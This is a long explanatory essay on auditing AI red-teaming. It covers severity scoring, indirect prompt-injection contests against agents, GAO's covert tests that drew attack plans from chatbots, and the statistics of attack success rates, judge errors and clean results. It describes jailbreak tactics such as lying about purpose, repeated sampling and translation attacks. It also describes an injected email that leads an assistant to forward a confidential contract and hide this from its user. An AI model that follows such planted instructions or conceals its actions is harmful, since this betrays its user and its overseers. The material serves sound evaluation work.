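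The two scores together give a severity of medium, high or critical. A working scanner, which looks for weak points in software or a network, is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if they named a target. If the user names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

A cover story such as "I am a penetration tester" isn't supposed to affect the score. This is hard to reconcile with treating a request to check one's own code as less serious, because an attacker can also lie about whose code it is. The score for that request reflects what the model could reasonably have believed. That is a fair way to grade the model's conduct, but the scanner works equally well for a user who lied about owning the code.

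In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model marked a response as a violation if it was offensive rather than defensive and specific enough to act on. A model with public parameters did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the two best were below 1% (at most 18 prompts each).

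A medium violation counts the same as a critical one in these percentages. The prompts were single messages from a fixed set, so the test was a benchmark with hostile questions. Oathout and colleagues advise scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also advise testing models as coding agents that write and run programs.

Scale's "capability uplift" score for the response measures how much the user still has to do. It doesn't subtract what they could have done without the model, so it doesn't measure added harm. A scanner that anyone can download would score as highly as a new one.

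Scale's results also complicate the comparison with a search engine. If a free model will answer 44% of these prompts, an attacker refused by a closed model can switch to the free one, and a closed model that gives the same answer adds little. But any developer could excuse almost any output this way by pointing to another developer's model. An auditor could report the comparison twice, once against a search engine and once against the best freely available model, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from other companies' decisions.

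### Agents misled by hidden instructions

Comparing the output with what a search engine returns makes little sense when the harm is an action an AI agent takes. Suppose an assistant can read a manager's email and send messages for her. An attacker who never uses the assistant sends her an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards a confidential contract, so the victim is the assistant's own user. The auditor should ask what the attacker could have done without the assistant. The answer is probably nothing, since the attacker had no access to her mailbox.

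*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in this kind of attack. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

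Concealment makes an exploit more severe. If the manager sees only a tidy summary of her inbox, she may not find out for months that her assistant has forwarded the contract, when she could otherwise have called a lawyer within minutes. Requiring concealment probably also lowered the success rates, since an attack that did harm but left a visible trace didn't meet both goals.

The rates look low, but a single successful exploit can compromise an entire system, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) points out in its report on an earlier competition. That competition ran in March and April 2025, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success.

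Such criteria are easier to apply to actions than to advice. An agent either tried to send the file or didn't, and no one has to judge whether a criminal would have found its answer useful. However, the tools in that contest were simulated, so a success proved only that the agent would give the harmful command. A real email system might have blocked it, for example by requiring the manager's approval for attachments.

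### The covert tests of 2026

In November 2026, the news media reported that investigators had obtained attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT and other chatbots. The source is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress. The report is dated October 16, and GAO released it on November 18. The tests took place in spring 2026 and also covered Gemini and Grok.

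GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) already used the term "red team" for covert tests of government agencies, in which investigators didn't notify the agency. Secrecy also helps in testing a company, because the company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about. The investigators therefore faced the same safeguards as any other customer.

GAO randomly assigned two of the four platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and obtained information about targets, locations and methods in under 12 hours per platform.

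*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, adds details about the method. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with ready-made prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. If they had used only those prompts, they would have reported that all four were safe. They succeeded only when they improvised in response to the platforms' answers. They had agreed to stop a test once a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

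The strongest part of GAO's work is how it checked the information. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from the electricity industry, according to Brinsa. They visited suggested locations, photographed materials in shops and looked up whether buying them would alert the authorities. GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out plans based on it. It acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

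*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of the plans put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. These errors are only mildly reassuring, since an attacker could have found them by going to look, as the investigators did.

The evidence that the results can be reproduced is weaker. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) states that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. Four successes in four tests are unlikely to be a fluke, but a second attempt on the same platform might have taken two hours or failed. GAO also didn't disclose which platform produced which plan, so a reader can't conclude that ChatGPT produced a bombing plan or use the report to rank the companies.

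On added harm, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new", but it is concerned that the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That could be a serious difference, particularly for someone with little skill. But GAO's summary doesn't mention a control group that used only a search engine, so the "weeks or months" figure seems to be an estimate.

The report shows that these four platforms can help plan an attack, and at least one of the companies doesn't claim otherwise. Mascaro quotes Anthropic as not disputing that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, although it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. The more informative result is that the investigators needed only common techniques, ordinary accounts and less than 12 hours.

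Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three, less than 1%, that fell short of its current policies. Yet the conversation still produced information GAO considered viable. Three bad answers may be enough for a plan, or the plan may have come partly from answers that looked acceptable on their own, which is why Scale scores whole conversations.

One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. By then, an attacker would already have had the information, but the company could perhaps still have prevented an attack by also alerting the police.

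To weigh the results properly, a reader would need the model versions, the full conversations, including failed attempts, each expert's verdict, and a comparison with people using only a search engine. GAO has good reason not to publish the conversations, and ABC News reports that the agency removed specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked. An auditor with confidential access could check the withheld material without making anything dangerous public.

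The auditor could also repeat the tests. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Ten new attempts on each of the four platforms, each limited to 12 hours, would take at most 480 hours. If most of them still succeeded, the companies could no longer attribute the results to older models.

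## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose an auditor repeats GAO's tests and gets a viable plan in seven of ten attempts on one platform and four of ten on another. The attack success rates are 70% and 40%, but that gap doesn't establish that the second platform is safer. The testers may have spent longer on the first platform, or the expert who read its plans may have been quicker to call a plan viable. With only ten attempts on each platform, the gap could also be due to chance.

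*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. This can happen because the two rates measure different things or because they measure the intended thing poorly.

### The rate and the quantity it estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the usual treatment, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the 65% as an *estimate* of the survival rate among everyone who might take the drug. Statisticians call that rate, which can't be observed, the *estimand*.

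In red-teaming, the attack success rate is the estimate. The estimand is the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal, written α. To say which kinds, the auditor needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts:

- The *success criterion* defines which responses count as harmful, as a perfectly reliable expert would apply it. The judge in the actual test only approximates that expert.
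- The *distribution of goals* sets out which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The requests in the test are a sample from it.
- The *conditions* are everything else that affects the attacker's chances, such as access, computing power and the number of tries.

The attack success rate depends on how often each goal comes up, which ordinary threat models rarely specify. Suppose the hospital's assistant always gives dangerous doses for two of the 40 high-risk drugs and never for the other 38. Its rate is 5% if every drug has equal weight, but 30% if drugs are weighted by use and staff ask about those two in 30% of their questions.

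Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that their estimands are worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, isn't comparable with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A confidence interval doesn't establish either, because it accounts only for sampling error.

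Researchers usually report "attack success rate" as the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed, and they count achieved goals in several ways. Suppose a red team tries ten jailbreak templates once each on the same 100 harmful requests, and each template succeeds on a different ten. Of the 1,000 attacks, 100 succeed, which is 10%. The best single template also scores 10%. But every request succeeds with some template, so the share of goals achieved is 100%. A paper could call any of these figures the attack success rate, which makes incoherent comparisons easy to miss.

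### Repeated attempts

If an attack has probability p of working on each independent try, the chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, a single try works 1% of the time. With 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 0.98.

The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a method in 2023 that leaves the harmful request unaltered and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. For each request, they took eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392, and submitted that one to the judge. For the rival method, they used 500 steps to compute a string of characters to add to the request, then took only one response. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the new method scored 0.89 and the rival 0.31, and Huang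 and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that this compares the best of 392 tries with a single try. The new method may be better, but these two numbers don't show that it is. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries as well, by using the strings it produced along the way.

They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance. These small chances hardly change the single-try average, but they make at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

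Repeating unaltered requests also did nearly as well as the best jailbreak in a large comparison by Chu and colleagues. They tested 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries for each request, against a baseline of unaltered requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model, which suggests that some elaborate methods did worse than repeating the unaltered request.

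Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its scores aren't evidence of how safe current models are. But the same arithmetic applies to any system that can answer the same request differently on different tries.

The effect also occurs at ordinary settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, using the default randomness of a popular program for running models. The model complied with none of them when asked once, but when they sent each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one success for half the requests.

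They also reversed a ranking by changing the number of tries. On Vicuna, another 2023 model, a method that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a science-fiction framing when it could collect up to 25 responses and the framing got one. Its success rate was 50 points lower when each could collect at most five. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

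The formula assumes that every request is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. Gray Swan's tracker lists a success rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model. That rate could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of success on each independent try, in which case 100 tries would succeed for about 76% of requests. It could also mean that 1.4% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case 100 tries would still succeed for only 1.4% of requests.

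To tell such cases apart, a tester has to try each request several times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, count the successes for each request in n tries, then fit a curve to how vulnerability varies between requests. This lets them predict the rate for a larger number of tries, N:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^c

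The exponent c comes from the fitted curve, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance of working. Suppose 60% of requests have worked after 100 tries. With c = 0.4, the formula predicts that 84% will have worked after 1,000 tries; with c = 0.1, it predicts 68%. When Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict those at 1,000, their average error was under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

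The prediction holds only if the attacker gets that many tries. If a company suspends accounts after ten suspicious requests, an auditor testing the whole system should measure success within the tries an account allows. Reporting the rate after one, ten and 100 tries is more useful than reporting just one of these, because some attackers keep trying longer than others.

### How judge errors distort the rate

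Even if two tests use the same requests and number of tries, equally safe systems can look different because judges miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

Suppose testers take one response per request, and a fraction α of the responses are truly harmful. The judge flags TPR·α of all responses correctly. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, is harmless, and the judge flags FPR·(1 − α) of all responses wrongly. The total is

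expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, with α = 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but its expected rates are 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Working backwards from those figures gives these counts for 100 responses from each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
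| Harmful responses flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Responses judged correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably worse because the judge is more likely to count its responses as successful attacks. Perhaps System B discusses a dangerous subject at length before declining to help. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is the same for both systems.

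The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

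For system A, the corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For system B, it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5. The correction works only if the auditor has measured the error rates on the kind of responses being scored.

Repeated attempts greatly inflate the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. If the attacker gets 392 tries per request and needs only one flagged response, the model will appear to fail on 98% of requests.

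### How accurate automated judges are

The crudest judges search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% with this kind of judge and 2.7% with a language model that graded whether the response was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final responses they read from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

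Better judges can come close to human verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in the first set and 95.2% in the second. JADES's developers also built the first set, while the developers of another of the judges built the second, so JADES's result on the second set is more persuasive.

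A judge can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. Only 73 of the set's 330 responses are successes, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. Mu's figures imply that the judge flagged 55 successes and 30 failures, and missed 18 successes. The attack success rate calculated from its labels would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If an auditor picked examples for a report from the flagged responses, about one in three would be a failed attack.

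*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges. People labelled 6,642 responses to attacks and considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, where guessing would be right half the time, four established judges did little better than guessing. One of them, the HarmBench judge, had been 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set, but here its accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack.

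The results differ largely because of how the researchers chose the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge can recognise, and left the responses most likely to fool a program. The near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't apply to a typical batch of responses. It is more relevant to attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one a judge flags. In one of the paper's comparisons, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

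A judge's errors can also decide whether a model passes a threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's estimates of what jailbreaks cost, compares its judge's labels with human labels for 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

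FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if the judge marked it successful on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. Biology was the only one of five subjects in which FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge may not be the reason, since its miss rate in biology is an estimate from only 60 successful attacks, and some expert-built jailbreaks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the two models' biology safeguards may be weaker than their results suggest.

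*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight open-weight models, reports high error rates for its judge, which passed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. The paper warns readers not to treat the benchmark's rates as precise.

A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses should give even a perfectly safe model an attack success rate of about 37.9%. Yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack was only 18.65%, and correcting it with the formula gives an impossible true rate of minus 42%. The judge's error rates must have been different on the benchmark's responses, perhaps because those included more obvious refusals than the 859 responses used to check the judge. An auditor therefore can't use a judge's published error rates to correct a new test, and someone has to label a sample of the new responses to measure the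 error rates again.

### Whether the requests are harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate would be misleading if the test contained the wrong requests. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. They reported that attacks in the political activities category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibited such uses.

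Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several were questions about whether the chatbot *could* do something forbidden, such as help to build an AI system for political lobbying. A chatbot could answer "yes" and ask for more details without giving any of that help. One of the supposedly harmful requests in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps.

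Only one of the ten requests in this category clearly broke the policy, and Llama 3 refused it. If it had answered the other nine, the attack success rate for the category would have been 90%.

A model may also score worse on hate speech than on crime because the test's hate-speech requests are subtler, just as a student may do better on a beginner's chemistry test than on a graduate physics exam. Chouldechova and colleagues think comparisons between categories make sense if the requests are drawn from real use of a deployed system. The rates then show which harm happens more often per harmful request, but not which safeguard is stronger.

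Maple and colleagues chose their requests more strictly. They began with about 12,000 and kept those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could produce something harmful. Within each category they then took the 75 that the most models had handled safely, so that an attack would have safeguards to defeat, and two people picked 24 of those. This should exclude harmless requests such as the dating tips. But the success rates are for a deliberately chosen set of requests, which may be easier or harder to jailbreak than harmful requests in general.

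Before testing begins, the hospital's auditor can do a simpler check by having the pharmacists read each planned request and judge whether a fully compliant answer would meet the criterion for a dangerous dose. If it wouldn't, the request may still help explore how the assistant behaves, but its result shouldn't be counted in the rate.

### When an auditor can use a rate

Much red-teaming does not aim at measurement, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. They exempt from their criticism work that looks for examples of failure as a kind of existence proof. The hospital's finding about the baby's weight, for example, needed a success criterion but no percentage. They also note that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before quantitative tests.

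Auditors who want to compare attack success rates can start with *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For automated tests, it advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for everything they compare, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance excludes red-teaming from its scope, but both steps make sense for red-teaming too.

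The rates from two versions of a benchmark by Maple and colleagues don't meet these conditions for comparison. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from text models by 19.8 percentage points in the earlier version and by 7.57 points in the new one. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, and Maple and colleagues say that the difference isn't direct evidence of improvement.

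Using the same judge for two systems isn't enough either, as the example of systems A and B shows. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method. This takes a lot of human labelling, which many audits won't have the budget for.

The easiest comparison to defend is between the same system before and after a fix. Suppose the company decides after all to deal with the long arguments that wore down its dosing assistant. The auditor runs the attack on the old and new versions with the same drugs, message limit, number of tries and judge. If the judge's error rates are also the same for both versions, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

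observed drop = (TPR − FPR) × true drop

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, a true drop of 20 percentage points in attack success rate would be measured as 12. The judge's errors make the drop look smaller, but they can't make it look like a rise as long as the judge is more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one.

The number of attempts also affects how precisely a change in the rate can be measured. The attack originally worked in 5 of 20 conversations. If it now works in 1 of 20, the rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is roughly 21 points either way, so the fix may have done nothing. With 200 conversations for each version and the same two rates, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

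The auditor also has to keep the judge's instructions the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the safety policies that language-model judges apply to AI agents. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when they reran the same instructions. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed between 32% and 71%. A company that reworded its judge's instructions between the two tests could create an apparent improvement or hide a real one. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model than the others they tested, showed no extra reversals from rewording that preserved the meaning, so a better judge may reduce this problem.

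Even with identical instructions, the fix can change how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge treats the old assistant's responses like system A's and the new assistant's like system B's, perhaps because the new version explains the danger in detail before refusing. The true rate falls from 50% to 30%, but the observed rate rises from 46% to 48%. A change in the judge's errors could also make the fix look more effective than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that adding an apology to the start of a response could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. The pharmacists should therefore label a sample of responses from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

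The claim also determines what the auditor should hold constant. If the company claims that its fix stops the attack in the report, the auditor should repeat that attack unchanged. If the company claims that the assistant now resists persistent users, the auditor should hold the attackers' skill and time constant but let the attackers look for new arguments.

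## What it shows when a red team finds nothing

An auditor sends 520 hostile prompts to a bank's chatbot, and it never reveals another customer's details. The bank could make three claims based on this result. "The auditor found no leaks" reports the test result. "Fewer than 1% of such prompts cause a leak" is an estimate, and whether the test supports it depends on how many prompts the auditor sent and where they came from. "The chatbot cannot leak customers' details" covers every possible prompt, so no number of clean tests can prove it. To support that last claim, the bank would do better to show that the chatbot has no connection to its customer records.

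### The rule of three

Statistics can help with the estimate. As with an attacker's repeated tries, n independent prompts that each have probability p of causing a leak all come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 520 prompts produces a leak, the upper 95% confidence limit on the leak rate is 0.57%, or about one leak in 174 prompts. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one leak. For a large number of prompts n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors know this shortcut as the "rule of three".

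Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the rule of three in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of that paper's examples. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, which is 12 times the old one's. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction.

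Surgeons face the same problem when they read a report of zero complications, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised them to remember the rule whenever they do. Drug companies also have to use it when a suspected side effect never appears in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An AI auditor could easily use it too. For example, the hospital's dosing assistant gave 20 sensible replies out of 20 after its fix, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

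Red teams also often find nothing in models that do fail. If one in 1,000 prompts causes a leak, a test of 520 prompts will find no leaks 59% of the time. At that rate, a chatbot that received a million such prompts a day would leak about 1,000 times a day.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The probability that the true rate is below 0.57% depends partly on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so the 95% limit doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the test evidence from prior belief by asking how far a clean result should shift that belief, whatever it was.

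An auditor whose red team finds nothing can compare two hypotheses, that the model is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe divided by the probability if its risk is acceptable. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many. The unsafe model would pass a test of 520 prompts 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%, so the test provides very little evidence.

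The same test is much more informative for a common harm. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. Kaur measures these changes in *bits*, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. The clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence for the common harm and 0.38 for the rarer one.

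She also calculates how many independent prompts a clean test needs, again assuming that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one:

| Purpose of the test | Unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep an unsafe model's chance of passing to about 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
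| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, that is enough for every purpose in the table, but if it fails on 0.1%, that is enough only to halve the odds. She takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run, and even that many wouldn't halve the odds at a failure rate of one in 100,000. She doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, because nobody has good figures. If it is, she thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence.

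The right row of the table depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a test that divides those odds by 100 when it finds nothing.

Kaur concludes that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts and a 1% rate, she gives 3.78 bits for the clean result and 2.77 for the failure, but both results favour the safer hypothesis. The unsafe model would be expected to produce about five failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. The comparison is irrelevant to a claim that the model never fails, because one reproduced failure refutes that claim.

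### Starting beliefs

If a clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, a reader who started at a 10% chance should now put it at about 1%, and a reader who started at 90% should put it at 50%. The auditor can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own starting odds, although the ratio depends on which two failure rates the auditor chose to compare.

Winkler and colleagues show that starting from a neutral belief, or *prior*, doesn't avoid the problem when the test has found nothing. For the contrast agent, a prior under which every risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely gives an upper limit of 1.8%, close to the result from the rule of three. Other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral put this limit lower, in some cases arbitrarily close to zero. All of these priors are absurd for a drug, since they imply a 50% chance that it harms more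 than half of patients.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. They set the new agent's average risk equal to the old agent's and assume a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the new agent's risk is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

An AI auditor could similarly start from the failure rate of a model's previous version. This would be reasonable after a small update, but much less so if the company had retrained the model or connected it to new tools. The company also benefits from the most favourable prior, so the auditor should show how the conclusion changes under a more pessimistic one.

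Deliberately pessimistic estimates can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false positive rate was at most 0.023%. Treating that limit as the actual rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the prior that the researchers chose after consulting medical experts gave 5.3%. An auditor who assumed the highest plausible false alarm rate would likewise be too quick to dismiss a red team's warning.

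### Related prompts and ordinary use

The calculations so far treat 520 prompts as 520 separate tests. Test writers often start with a few dozen ideas and write many variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the effective size is about 153, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If ρ is 1, the 520 prompts amount to only about 21 tests. Kaur cautions that putting an effective size into the rule of three is an approximation, and recommends that developers also report a limit from a model that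 accounts for the families directly.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes similar confusion. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The company sampled five responses per prompt but didn't say how many of them were more harmful than a refusal. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one such response, but not the share of all responses, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

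A large and varied test can still consist of the wrong prompts. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A clean result on such a set puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the set. If a chatbot leaks details when a customer pastes in the wrong account number, a test with no such prompt will miss the leak, even if it happens every day.

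Kaur's comparison concerns ordinary use. Real attackers may well write prompts like those in the benchmarks, but she knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they do. She thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

The rule of three doesn't work for the individual prompts in an adaptive campaign, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. If an expert wrongly decides at the start that role play is the most promising approach, the mistake may spoil all 100 of her messages. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. For a second trial, someone else, or the same program with a new random seed, has to start without any information from the first.

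If each campaign counts as one trial, ten clean campaigns of 500 messages each show that a campaign of this kind has at most a 26% chance of success. Counting each message as a trial would give 5,000 clean trials and wrongly put the failure rate below 0.06%. With only one clean campaign, the upper limit is 95%, which is hardly worth reporting.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the auditor knows how good the team is. Kaur's formula for the bits in one clean campaign is

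log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

where q₁ is the probability that the team finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ is the probability that it reports one in a safe model. She illustrates it with invented rates, which here belong to two teams:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Safe models flagged | 10% | 85% |
| Unsafe models passed | 10% | 10% |
| Safe models passed | 90% | 15% |
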